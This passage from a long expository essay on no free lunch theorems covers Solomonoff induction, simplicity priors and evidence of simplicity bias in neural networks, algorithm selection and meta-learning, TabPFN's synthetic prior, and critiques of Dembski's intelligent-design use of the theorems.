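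If a program generates the sequence, the predictor makes only a limited number of errors. Suppose the program is 500 bits long. Then M(x) never falls below 2^(−500), however long x becomes. The product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the bits that came up is also at least 2^(−500). Each time the predictor gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, this product at least halved, so this can happen at most 500 times, even if the sequence never ends.

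The general bound also covers environments with some randomness, such as a machine that makes good coffee 70% of the time, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. Let μ be the true probabilities, and let a predictor's *log loss* L be the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each bit that came up. Then for every sequence x,

L(M, x) − L(μ, x) ≤ K(μ) + constant

This holds because M is equivalent to a weighted average of all computable ways of assigning probabilities, in which μ has weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). M(x) is therefore at least that weight times μ(x), and taking logarithms gives the bound. Sterkenburg (2026) adds in *Solomonoff Induction* that the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

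### Lattimore and Hutter's free lunch

Solomonoff's predictor receives feedback after every guess on whether it was right, whereas the learner in Wolpert's theorem gets its examples first and no feedback afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) showed in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a simplicity prior gives a free lunch in Wolpert's setting too.

Suppose a function labels every string of n bits 0 or 1, and a learner has seen all the labels except a fixed number k. If every label so far is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise it makes whichever constant prediction has the lower expected error, which is at most 1/2 because "always 0" is wrong exactly when "always 1" is right. Under a simplicity prior, the probability of the function that is 1 everywhere stays above some fixed level as n grows, while the functions that match it on the examples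 but have exceptions among the k unseen strings become less and less probable. For large enough n, the learner's average error is therefore below 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and the learner in the proof exploits only one pattern. Their second, more useful result concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its examples. When the examples are a small random share of the inputs, the learner's error on the other inputs is at most about twice the target function's complexity, K(f), divided by the number of examples, ignoring some constants. For a function with a complexity of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples out of a million inputs, the error is at most about 2%.

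It matters that the examples are chosen at random. If a dial makes bad coffee on its lower half and good coffee on its upper half, and all the examples come from the lower half, the simplest consistent function is "always bad", which is wrong for the entire upper half. No program can carry out this method exactly, because no program can compute K for every function.

### Evidence from data and neural networks

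These results help only if real problems resemble draws from a simplicity prior. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the main empirical case for this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, arguing that real data are simple and that neural networks are biased toward simple functions.

The first experiment was to compress some common data sets. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but it reduced a shuffled copy only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from structure in the text.

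Labels can be compressible too. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and assigns each of its answers a probability of 90%. Anyone who has the inputs and the classifier can store 100,000 yes-or-no labels in about 47,000 bits. This saves space overall if the classifier takes fewer than about 53,000 bits. Fewer than one in a billion sets of random labels would allow a saving of even 30 bits. Goldblum and colleagues turn this into their own no free lunch theorem, in which no classifier can do appreciably better than guessing on a large set of random labels unless its code is comparably long.

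They also use a bound on a classifier's error on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n examples, that error exceeds the error on the examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length of the compressed classifier. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, a classifier of 1,000 bits has a margin of about 6 percentage points. For one of a million bits, the margin is more than 100 points, which is useless.

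Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the preference for simplicity extends beyond a network's intended field. They used tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false here. They still performed well, and the bound accounted for most of their performance. This is good evidence that a network with a bias designed for photographs can still work on other kinds of data. It's weaker evidence about problems in general, because people had selected these tables as classification tasks.

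The next experiment used GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. The researchers generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of its shortest formula. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. This bias toward simple sequences was stronger in the largest model than in much smaller ones.

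GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the team also sampled binary sequences from GPT-2, an older model, both after training and with random parameters. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Among ten-bit sequences, untrained models produced the simplest ones exponentially more often than complex ones. For 100-bit sequences, the averages over 100,000 samples were as follows.

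| Source of the sequences | Mean complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2 (three sizes) | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, medium | 48.41 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

The gap between the untrained models and the coin is only about a third of a bit, although with so many samples chance can't explain it. Nearly all of the preference for simplicity at this length came from training. The measure also detects only repetition, so it would count the binary digits of π as complex even though a short program can print them.

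A last experiment showed how a preference for simplicity can make one learner suitable for both small and large data sets. GoogLeNet, a small image network, scored 93.8% on the small data set CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet. ViT-B/16, a large network, scored 72.0% and 81.1%. Blending their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the large network, gave 93.9% and 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, another small data set, the blend was about three points worse than GoogLeNet alone.

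Researchers have since looked for the source of the preference. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who filled simple networks with random parameters and recorded which yes-or-no functions resulted. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is an estimate of its complexity from a standard compression method. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings. They also report that Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data alone can't explain that network's success on new inputs, so the network must already have had a suitable bias.

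### The choice of language

K depends on the programming language. If c bits of code are enough to make language U run programs written in language V, then K in U is at most c bits greater than K in V. Defenders of simplicity priors take this result, the *invariance theorem*, to show that the choice of language hardly matters. The constants in Lattimore and Hutter's error bound are around 100 to 500 for what they consider a natural language, which is negligible with a million labels but far too large with twenty.

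The theory doesn't require the language to be natural, though. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit program prints the complete table of a chosen espresso machine. As Sterkenburg stresses, a sequence's complexity in two languages can differ by as much as we like if we choose the languages after fixing the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff's priors can take any shape on sequences of a given finite length. So for any finite search space, some language has a simplicity prior that favours hill descending over hill climbing.

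### Sequences that defeat the predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit a bit that the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never learns this sequence. If the predictor is a computer program, another program can generate the sequence, so the sequence is computable too.

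Solomonoff's predictor avoids that conclusion only because no program can compute it. A sequence built to defeat it is also uncomputable, so the error bound doesn't apply. Programs can compute approximations that eventually converge to its probabilities, but there is no general way to tell how close an approximation is. Sterkenburg concludes that any approximation someone actually runs lacks the predictor's main attraction, a guarantee that covers every computable sequence.

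Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proved without assuming any prior that every learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. A learner succeeds on an infinite sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. The terms before that point determine the rest of the sequence, because each later term is whatever the learner predicts from the earlier ones. There are only countably many finite openings but uncountably many infinite sequences, so every learner fails on all but countably many sequences. A second learner that always makes the opposite prediction succeeds on none of the sequences where the first succeeds.

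A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero. A learner can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these sequences still form a *meagre* set. A set is meagre if, when two players take turns adding any finite block of bits to a sequence, the second player can always keep the final sequence out of the set. Here, the second player can do so by adding enough bits that the learner gets wrong on each turn to bring the learner's share of mistakes up to a half. Belot has similar results for learners that forecast probabilities, and for computable learners that face only computable sequences.

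These theorems rule out a learner that succeeds everywhere, but they don't show that a simplicity prior is a poor choice. Someone who thinks short programs generate the world's data can accept everything Belot proves, because a meagre set can have probability 1. For example, the sequences in which half the bits are 1s in the long run form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1.

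### Whether simplicity is justified or assumed

Wolpert replies that proposals of this kind replace one prior with another that needs its own justification. Past success alone can't justify the new prior, because predicting which problems will come next is also a learning problem.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept this point and use it against Goldblum's group, whose case rests on past success. They ask what the low complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect it to continue. Their own defence favours whatever is accessible to the person or program making the prediction, and gives up on finding an absolute measure of simplicity. For example, *Hamlet* has a short description for someone with an internet connection, who can retrieve the text with a one-line command.

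Formally, they give Solomonoff's predictor access to a store of information, q, which could contain everything on the web, including other programming languages. They then compare this predictor, M^q, with any rival program p:

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

The term MI^q(p : x) measures how much information the rival's code p contains about the data x beyond what is already in q. If someone has secretly tasted twenty cups and written the results into a program, that program can beat M^q by at most about 20 bits of log loss, plus the constant. Rivals can't produce such information from nothing, so no realistic rival does much better than M^q.

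This position is easier to defend than the claim that the world is simple, because the inequality holds for every sequence, but it guarantees less. If the cups follow no pattern, M^q predicts as badly as any other method. The comparison also ignores computing time, and a perverse choice of underlying language could make the constant enormous.

Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity contributes anything to such guarantees. The predictor learns every computable environment because it gives each one some positive weight, and many other sets of weights would do the same. The weights must favour some hypotheses, since at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more, but the theory doesn't determine which ones. The advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor also gives engineers little guidance, because for any program that makes predictions, one can choose a language and a limit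 on computing time under which that program counts as an approximation. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to work out which assumptions are built into a given network and where they are appropriate.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises similar doubts about explanations of deep learning. Large networks can fit even random labels almost perfectly, yet they often generalise well after fitting real labels perfectly. Many researchers explain this by saying that training selects the simplest function that fits. Classical learning theory does prove a link between simplicity and good generalisation, but the proof concerns the simplicity of the hypothesis class, which can be small even if each function in it is complicated. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of individual functions, and argue that the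 appeal to simplicity relies on an extra, unstated assumption.

The bound that Goldblum's group used concerns a single compressed classifier, so it may look like the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior. I think they are right on this point, and the bound can't explain why a short classifier fitted the data in the first place. It is still useful, because after training an engineer can measure the compressed classifier and get a valid guarantee for that data set without assuming that the world is simple.

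Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to fill this gap without endorsing any. One is to adopt as a basic principle that the world is simple, but that comes close to assuming what needs explaining. Another is that people make data simple by how they collect and classify it, an explanation that fits curated tables better than text gathered from the internet. A more modest approach is to defend the preference for simplicity separately for each kind of task. That is easier to check, but it gives up the single assumption that was supposed to serve every field.

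## Choosing, combining and learning algorithms

Instead of looking for one assumption that suits every field, a practitioner can keep many algorithms and choose among them case by case. The computer scientist John Rice formalised this idea in 1976 as the *algorithm selection problem*. It has four parts:

- the *features* φ(p), which are cheap measurements of a problem p
- a *portfolio* of algorithms
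- the *performance* J(p, a) of each algorithm a on p
- a *selector*, which chooses an algorithm using only the features

The ideal choice is the algorithm with the highest J(p, a), but finding it directly would mean running every algorithm in the portfolio. Most selectors therefore learn from past runs. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a version in which a model predicts each algorithm's performance from the features, and the selector chooses the algorithm with the highest prediction.

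### SATzilla and other portfolios

The best-known portfolio is SATzilla, a program for SAT, the general form of 3-SAT in which clauses can have any length. No SAT solver is best on every formula, so SATzilla chooses a solver for each one (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011, *SATzilla*). It uses a sample of formulas to fit models that predict how well each solver will do from a formula's features, then chooses a solver for a new formula based on these predictions. SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze in the 2007 SAT Competition. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) replaced these models with a simpler method that relies on the most similar formulas in the training set.

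Choosing well can make a large difference. According to *ASlib* (2015), which presents a library of benchmarks for selectors, choosing the best solver for each formula from a group of 35 would solve 92% of the formulas. But competitions favour formulas that are hard for existing solvers, so a selector's results there may not carry over to the mix of easy and hard formulas found in practice.

Selection also works for black-box optimizers. Tanaka and colleagues tested a selector that chose among six optimizers on BBOB, a standard suite of 24 test functions, each with many shifted and rotated versions. The selector beat the best single optimizer in 70% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win, even though it used about 5% of its evaluations to measure features of the functions.

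Instead of choosing one algorithm, a user can run several on the same problem. The survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) covers two ways to do this, schedules and parallel portfolios. If 35 solvers take turns in equal slices of time, the first answer arrives after at most about 35 times as long as the fastest solver needs alone. This guarantee holds for every formula and requires no knowledge of which solver is fastest, but a 35-fold slowdown is hard to justify when the solvers are about equally good.

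### A selector is also an algorithm

Suppose the owner of the three-position espresso machine has two search methods, one that tries a before c and one that tries c before a. The owner first tastes the coffee at b and uses the result as a feature for choosing between them, taking the first method if the coffee is good and the second if it is bad. The whole procedure chooses the next setting from the record so far, so it is itself a search algorithm. It finds a good cup within two evaluations on 6 of the 8 machines, the same number as the adaptive and fixed algorithms. Reversing the selection rule also gives 6.

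SATzilla reads the formula, so it isn't a black-box searcher, but it still has to learn from past runs which solver suits which features. That is a supervised learning problem, so Wolpert's theorem for learning applies to it. On a kind of formula missing from those runs, a selector that picks the solver that won most often does no better than one that picks the solver that lost most often, averaged over all possible ways of matching kinds of formula to solvers.

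Combining answers doesn't help either, on average over all problems, but it can help when each attempt is right more often than not. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) studies ways of building reliable problem-solvers out of unreliable ones. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones also helps. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 90/30 = 3, which raises the probability from 60% to about 82%.

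Aksu also shows that no such combination beats its basic solver when averaged over all families of problems. For example, a solver that outputs "yes" 60% of the time is right 60% of the time when the correct answer is yes and 40% of the time when it is no. Voting changes these figures to 98% and 2%, but the average stays at 50%. Voting is useful only when there is reason to think the solver is right more often than wrong, and checking is useful only when the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones.

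### Searching for heuristics

A *hyper-heuristic* searches among heuristics for one that works well. In *There Is a Free Lunch for Hyper-Heuristics, Genetic Programming and Computer Scientists* (2009), Riccardo Poli and Mario Graff argued that the no free lunch theorem need not apply to such a search. The heuristics are the points of the search space, and each problem defines an objective function that gives every heuristic a score. All hyper-heuristics perform equally well on average only if the set of these objective functions is closed under permutation, and in many practical situations it is not.

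The three small machines with one good position illustrate this. The positions can be tried in six orders. Each order can serve as a heuristic, and its score is the number of cups it needs to find good coffee. On any of the three machines, two orders need one cup, two need two and two need three. These scores could be arranged among the six orders in 90 ways, but only three arrangements occur, one for each machine. The higher-level set therefore isn't closed, although the set of machines is.

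A hyper-heuristic can exploit this. If the order a, b, c needs two cups, the good position must be b, so any order that starts with b needs only one. A hyper-heuristic that uses this inference finds a best order after 5/3 tests on average, while one that tests the six orders alphabetically needs three.

Poli and Graff's result is compatible with the regress because it counts tests of heuristics, and each test uses evaluations of the machine. By the time the first test ends, the owner has found the good cup. The search is worthwhile if the owner can reuse the winning order on later machines, which requires those machines to resemble the first.

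Language models that write algorithms, like those in Lehre's experiments, can work from a description of the problem class instead of past runs.

### Learning from past problems

Wolpert suggests recording how search algorithms perform on a random sample of real problems, then training a learning program on the records to predict which algorithm will do better. The hope is to learn something useful about P(f) without writing it down. This is a form of *meta-learning*, the use of experience with many problems to improve how a program learns or searches on the next one.

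Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bound for choosing a classifier also applies to choosing a solver by its record on past problems, with whole problems in place of inputs. Suppose 35 solvers have each attempted 1,000 past formulas within a time limit, and the user keeps the one with the fewest failures. If the past and future formulas are independent draws from the same source, the chosen solver's expected failure rate exceeds the best solver's by at most √(ln 35 / 2,000), or about 4 percentage points. A selector that can assign a different solver to each of ten kinds of formula has 35^10 possible forms, which raises the margin to about 13 points. Bringing it back to 4 points would take 10,000 past formulas.

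As with classifiers, the bound doesn't help under a uniform prior. Under other priors, it relies on the assumption that future problems will come from the same source as past ones, rather than on an assumption about the problems' structure.

Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost defended meta-learning on similar grounds in *Toward a Justification of Meta-learning* (2005). They distinguished the weak assumption that real problems don't follow a uniform distribution from the strong assumption that someone knows the distribution, at least roughly. Meta-learning can get from the weak assumption to useful knowledge by gathering evidence across problems. They accepted that it still requires assumptions, but thought this reasonable because researchers make them anyway. Their defence is convincing as long as new problems come from the same source as the earlier ones. Wolpert is correct to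 object that this is itself an assumption, but people can at least test it by trying a selector on problems from a different source.

### When the source changes

Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, ran this test with eight optimizers and four sources of problems. Two sources were the academic suites BBOB and CEC. The other two were planning robot movements and planning drone flight paths. The researchers trained selectors on one source, tested them on all four, and compared them with a baseline that always predicts each optimizer's average performance in training.

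On problems with six variables, the selectors mostly failed to beat this baseline on a new source. Many had learned little more than which optimizer usually performed best. Selectors trained on BBOB chose the same optimizer 90% of the time, and those trained on drone problems did so 96% of the time. The largest exception was for selectors trained on CEC and tested on drone problems, which improved on the baseline by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When training and testing both used a mix of all four sources, every selector beat the baseline. This would be expected if selection depends on training and test problems coming from the same sources.

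A test can also hide the problem. In *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, Petelin and Cenikj (2025) trained models to rank five optimizers on BBOB and measured the share of pairs of optimizers that each model put in the wrong order. The results below are for training and test sets that contained different versions of the same 24 functions.

| Information the model used | Pairs in the wrong order |
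|---|---|
| None, random ranking | about 50% |
| Average ranks in training | about 30% |
| Standard features | about 10% |
| Only the name of the function | about 5% |

A model given only the function's name did best, because it could use the optimizers' earlier rankings on that function. The name is no help in deciding how to search a new function. When the test functions were absent from training, all the models except the random one performed about as well as the average ranks.

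Tanaka and colleagues found a subtler version of this failure. They chose two optimizers that use only the ranking of the values they find, so stretching the scale without changing the ranking affects neither. A model predicting which optimizer would win explained 85% of the variation on the original functions but only 23% on the stretched ones, because it had relied on details of the scale that don't affect the optimizers. On entirely new functions, the models they tested typically did worse than predicting the average.

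### TabPFN: a prior made of synthetic tables

Someone who doesn't have enough past problems can try inventing them. TabPFN, a neural network from the company Prior Labs, predicts a missing column in a table, such as whether each patient in a hospital's records has a disease. Its developers train it on artificial tables, so the program that generates those tables is an explicit prior over problems.

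According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the program first chooses a size for the table and generates a random diagram of causes and effects, in which arrows lead from causes to their effects and never form a loop. It fills the variables that have no causes with random noise, then calculates each of the others from its causes, using randomly chosen formulas. Finally, it picks some variables as the known columns and one as the column to predict, and adds complications like those in real data.

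During training, the network sees some rows of each table with their answers and predicts the answers for other rows. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this training pushes the network's predictions towards those of a Bayesian whose prior is the table generator. TabPFN-3 was trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, which are small units of data.

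A user gives the network a real table with some answers missing. The network condenses each row into a list of numbers, compares the incomplete rows with the complete ones and predicts the missing answers. Its parameters don't change, so learning a new table takes seconds.

The usual rivals are *boosted trees*, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares the latest version of TabPFN with three boosted-tree programs and with AutoGluon, which automatically trains and combines many kinds of model. The comparison uses TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. The boosted trees had the advantage of extensive tuning and of combining several tuned versions. Scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

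| Method | Elo rating | Training seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, four-hour setting | 1737 | 11.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1352 | 693 |

TabPFN-3.5's lead corresponds to beating LightGBM about 93% of the time and AutoGluon about 68% of the time, so on this benchmark one network with a well-chosen prior does better than a large portfolio. The no free lunch theorem for learning implies that TabPFN can succeed only because real tables are similar enough to the artificial ones it was trained on.

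The resemblance has limits. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested earlier networks of this type on 142 data sets, including some where the test rows came from a hospital or country absent from the training rows. The networks did well on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but conventional models did better on larger tables and on new groups, such as unseen hospitals or countries. The results also depend on which tables are chosen. Prior Labs had found that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on 13 large data sets, but in *Beyond IID* it fell far behind conventional models on 22 large ones. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small data sets about diabetes and heart disease but lost on two collections of hospital records, scoring 0.792 against XGBoost's 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU.

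Prior Labs has responded by changing the prior. Its *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) handled up to 50,000 rows but did poorly on rapidly oscillating patterns, so the company had the generator for TabPFN-3 produce better examples of them. For TabPFN-3.5, it added more realistic tables in which the test rows belong to a new group. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional models on grouped data of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned neural networks still lead on grouped data when larger tables are included.

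Real data can shape the prior more directly. A variant of TabPFN-2.5 improved after further training on real tables, but TabPFN-3 later outperformed it after training only on artificial ones. Real problems still influenced the generator of those artificial tables, because its designers knew where earlier versions had failed. They manually adjusted the prior to suit past problems, a process that meta-learning automates. Their changes will help with future tables only if those tables resemble the ones that guided the changes.

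## Intelligent design and the conservation of information

TabPFN's engineers fitted its prior to real tables by hand. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, argues that evolution needs similar tuning and that an intelligent designer must have supplied it. He is a leading advocate of *intelligent design*, the view that some features of living things could only be the work of an intelligent agent. His 2002 book *No Free Lunch* takes its title from the theorems.

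### The argument of 2002

The mathematician Olle Häggström reconstructed the book's reasoning in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005). It comes down to four steps:

1. Evolution is a search through possible genomes, and genomes that produce complex organisms are too rare for blind search to find.
2. Averaged over all fitness functions, no search does better than blind search.
3. Evolution can therefore have succeeded only if its way of searching suited the actual fitness function.
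4. Only an intelligent designer could have arranged that.

Häggström accepts the first step. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and he puts the odds against a random one producing a complex creature at 10^1000 to one or worse. The second step is the no free lunch theorem, and the third is close to what Wolpert and Macready concluded. The fourth concerns where a match between an algorithm and a problem came from, which the theorem doesn't explain because it only covers how well the two match.

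In his 2002 review of Dembski's book, *William Dembski's treatment of the no free lunch theorems is written in jello*, Wolpert complained that the argument was too informal and imprecise to judge right or wrong. Häggström gives a version of the argument that is precise enough to test, and he thinks it fails.

### Mutations and neighbouring genomes

The theorem applies to evolution if every assignment of fitnesses to genomes is equally probable. Häggström points out that the fitnesses of any two genomes are then independent, even if the genomes differ by only one letter of DNA. Changing one letter would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, which would almost certainly not produce a living creature. He adds that human genomes mutate often enough that we would all be dead if this were the case.

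In reality, most single-letter changes in human DNA have no detectable effect on fitness. The biologist Joe Felsenstein makes the same comparison in *Conservation of arguments* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025). A random genome differs from a human one at about three quarters of its sites, or 2.25 billion, so under the uniform prior one mutation would do as much damage as changing all of those sites. Every gene would also interact strongly with every other, whereas actual genes that affect earwax have little effect on the kidneys.

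The uniform prior over fitness landscapes rules out learning that a landscape is smooth. Häggström shows this with a thought experiment. Suppose biologists sample 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes and find that the two members of each pair always have nearly the same fitness, while fitness varies widely between pairs. Anyone would conclude that neighbours tend to be alike, but under the uniform prior these results give no reason to expect the next pair to be alike. This is a good reason not to treat the prior as neutral, even though it averages over smooth landscapes as well as rough ones.

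Dembski also argues that if the uniform prior is wrong, a designer must have shaped the landscape. Häggström replies that nobody had a reason to expect the laws of nature to produce a uniform prior, so its failure needs no special explanation. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary science is good at explaining why. He grants that this smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that evolution can reach the highest peaks, but showing that it can't would require studying realistic landscapes.

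The second step may also prove less than Dembski needs, because a search that does no better than blind search fails only if good genomes are rare enough. In an analysis that PvM (2006) introduced in *Intelligent Design Explained*, Erik Tellgren argued that evolution's absolute performance is not prohibitively bad even on random landscapes.

### Rivals and targets

Other critics thought the theorem didn't apply because evolution is more complicated than a search of a fixed landscape. The biologist H. Allen Orr (2002) objected in a review of the book that fitness functions change over time. Wolpert, and later Orr, objected that organisms evolve against one another. Häggström finds neither point convincing. Wolpert and Macready had already proved a version of the theorem for changing functions, and averaging over all the ways fitness might depend on which other genomes are present gives another.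 The free lunches that Wolpert and Macready found in coevolution don't support the second objection much, because they mostly depend on someone choosing a champion.

Dembski answered differently in a 2005 reply to Orr, saying that his book had devoted a section to coevolution and that coevolution only moves the problem elsewhere. According to *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (The Panda's Thumb, 2011), another defender, Eric Holloway, argued that critics who appeal to evolution's complications accept that the theorem applies to the simple case. Holloway's argument may be a fair reply to Orr, but not to Häggström, whose objection concerns the simple case.

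Mark Perakh raised another difficulty in *There Is a Free Lunch After All*, a 2004 book chapter that distinguishes searches with a target from searches without one. Evolution has no target organisms. The lack of a target doesn't put evolution outside the theorem's scope, since the theorem covers any performance measure, including the highest fitness found. The distinction matters more for Dembski's later work, which measures the chance of hitting a chosen target.

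### Active information

Dembski developed that work with Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, compare the probability p that a blind search hits the target with the probability q that an assisted search does. The *active information* of the assisted search is

log₂(q/p)

measured in bits. It is positive if the assistance helps and negative if it misleads.

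Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8/100,000. Someone who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, so eight guesses succeed with probability 8/3,125. That is 32 times as high, so the knowledge provides 5 bits of information.

Dembski often applies the idea to a program, described in Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, that turns random letters into the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL by repeatedly making altered copies and keeping the one closest to the phrase. A random string of 28 letters and spaces has about a 1 in 10^40 chance of matching the phrase, while the program is practically certain to succeed, so its active information is about 133 bits. Dembski is right that these bits come from the fitness function, which contains the phrase.

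The number of bits depends on the baseline, though, and Dembski and Marks acknowledge that "other baselines can be used". If the lock's maker uses only even digits and everyone knows it, the natural baseline is 8/3,125, and the same guesses have no active information. Extra guesses also add active information, even if the guesser knows nothing about the problem. Compared with a single guess, 1,024 random guesses at a rare target have about 10 bits.

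*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) defines an adaptation as complex if random search would take extremely long to find it, and notes that the time depends on how much of the adaptation is already in place. If 27 of the 28 characters in Dawkins's phrase are correct, changing a random position to a random character completes it with probability 1/756, so the remaining difficulty is under 10 bits, compared with 133 bits for the whole phrase. Evolution works from organisms that already function, so the chance of assembling a genome from nothing is a poor baseline for most evolutionary steps.

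The choice of target can also inflate the figure. Each poker hand has a probability of 1 in 2,598,960, so someone who named the target after the deal could credit the dealer with 21 bits of active information every time. Dembski tries to prevent this by requiring the target to match an independent pattern, which he calls *specified complexity*, but Häggström finds the term's exact meaning very difficult to work out.

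### The search for a search

Dembski and Marks (2010) consider how hard it is to find a good search, meaning one that contains active information. In *The Search for a Search*, they prove that this is at least as hard as the original problem if searches are drawn at random in a certain way.

Suppose only one of ten positions on an espresso machine's dial makes good coffee, and the owner may taste one cup. A search is a list of ten probabilities, one for each position. Blind search gives each position a probability of 1/10. A search that gives the good position 1/2 has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of active information.

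Dembski and Marks treat all such lists as equally likely. With K positions, the share of lists that give the good position a probability of at least q is

(1 − q)^(K−1)

With three positions, the possible lists fill a triangle. The lists that are good enough fill a smaller copy, with sides 1 − q times as long, so its area is (1 − q)² of the whole. With ten positions and q = 1/2, the share is (1/2)^9, or 1 in 512, so a search worth 2.3 bits takes 9 bits of information to find.

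The figure of 9 bits depends on how the lists are drawn. If every search instead splits its probability equally between two positions, there are 45 possible searches, and 9 of them include the good position. One search in five is therefore good enough, which corresponds to 2.3 bits, exactly the information gained by using such a search.

The cost can't fall below that in any collection that treats the positions alike, because the average chance of success across such a collection is 1/10. If more than a fifth of the searches succeeded at least half the time, the average would be higher. Dembski and Marks call the result about the average "conservation of uniformity". It rests on the same symmetry as Wolpert's average over all priors.

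They also prove that an arbitrary assumption about the target makes a search worse than blind search on average, but this result depends on averaging bits instead of successes. Suppose the owner gives one position a probability of 1/2 and each of the other nine 1/18. Averaged over the ten places where the good coffee might be, the chance of success is still 1/10. The average active information is about −0.5 bits, because on a logarithmic scale the nine small losses add up to more than the one large gain.

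*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez 2016) proves a more general result and draws no conclusion about design. If each query of a blind search succeeds with probability p, then at most a fraction p/q of search problems give a particular algorithm a per-query success rate of q or more. For a target that covers a millionth of the space, the algorithm can reach a success rate of one half on at most one problem in 500,000. Picking out a problem on which the algorithm gains b bits over blind search therefore takes at least b bits of information.

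Montañez presents this as an answer to critics of the uniform prior, because the fraction of favourable problems is a simple count and is small whatever the distribution of real problems. But real problems could all come from that small fraction. Montañez accepts this, and says that an expected net gain requires a distribution biased towards favourable problems.

Montañez's count pairs every target with every possible body of information, such as a fitness function, and in most pairs the two are unrelated. In evolution, this would mean keeping the fitness landscape fixed while choosing at random which genomes count as successes. A population that climbs towards high fitness would miss nearly all such targets, but this doesn't count against evolution, because evolutionary success depends on fitness itself. Montañez notes that targets and information are tightly linked in many natural settings,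 and that a search can exploit the link.

### A law of conservation of information

Dembski now describes these results as a law of nature. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he summarises his 2025 monograph on the subject and compares the law to the second law of thermodynamics, since both state what can't happen. He believes searches only redistribute existing information.

Dembski (2026), in *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity*, gives the simplest version of the argument. For any two events E and F,

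P(F) × P(E|F) ≤ P(E)

where P(E|F) is the probability of E given F. The left side is the probability that both happen, which can't exceed the probability that E happens. If F makes E certain, F must be at least as improbable as E. Dembski concludes that explaining complex life by a favourable fitness landscape only moves the improbability to the landscape, and that Darwinism therefore can't explain complexity by simplicity.

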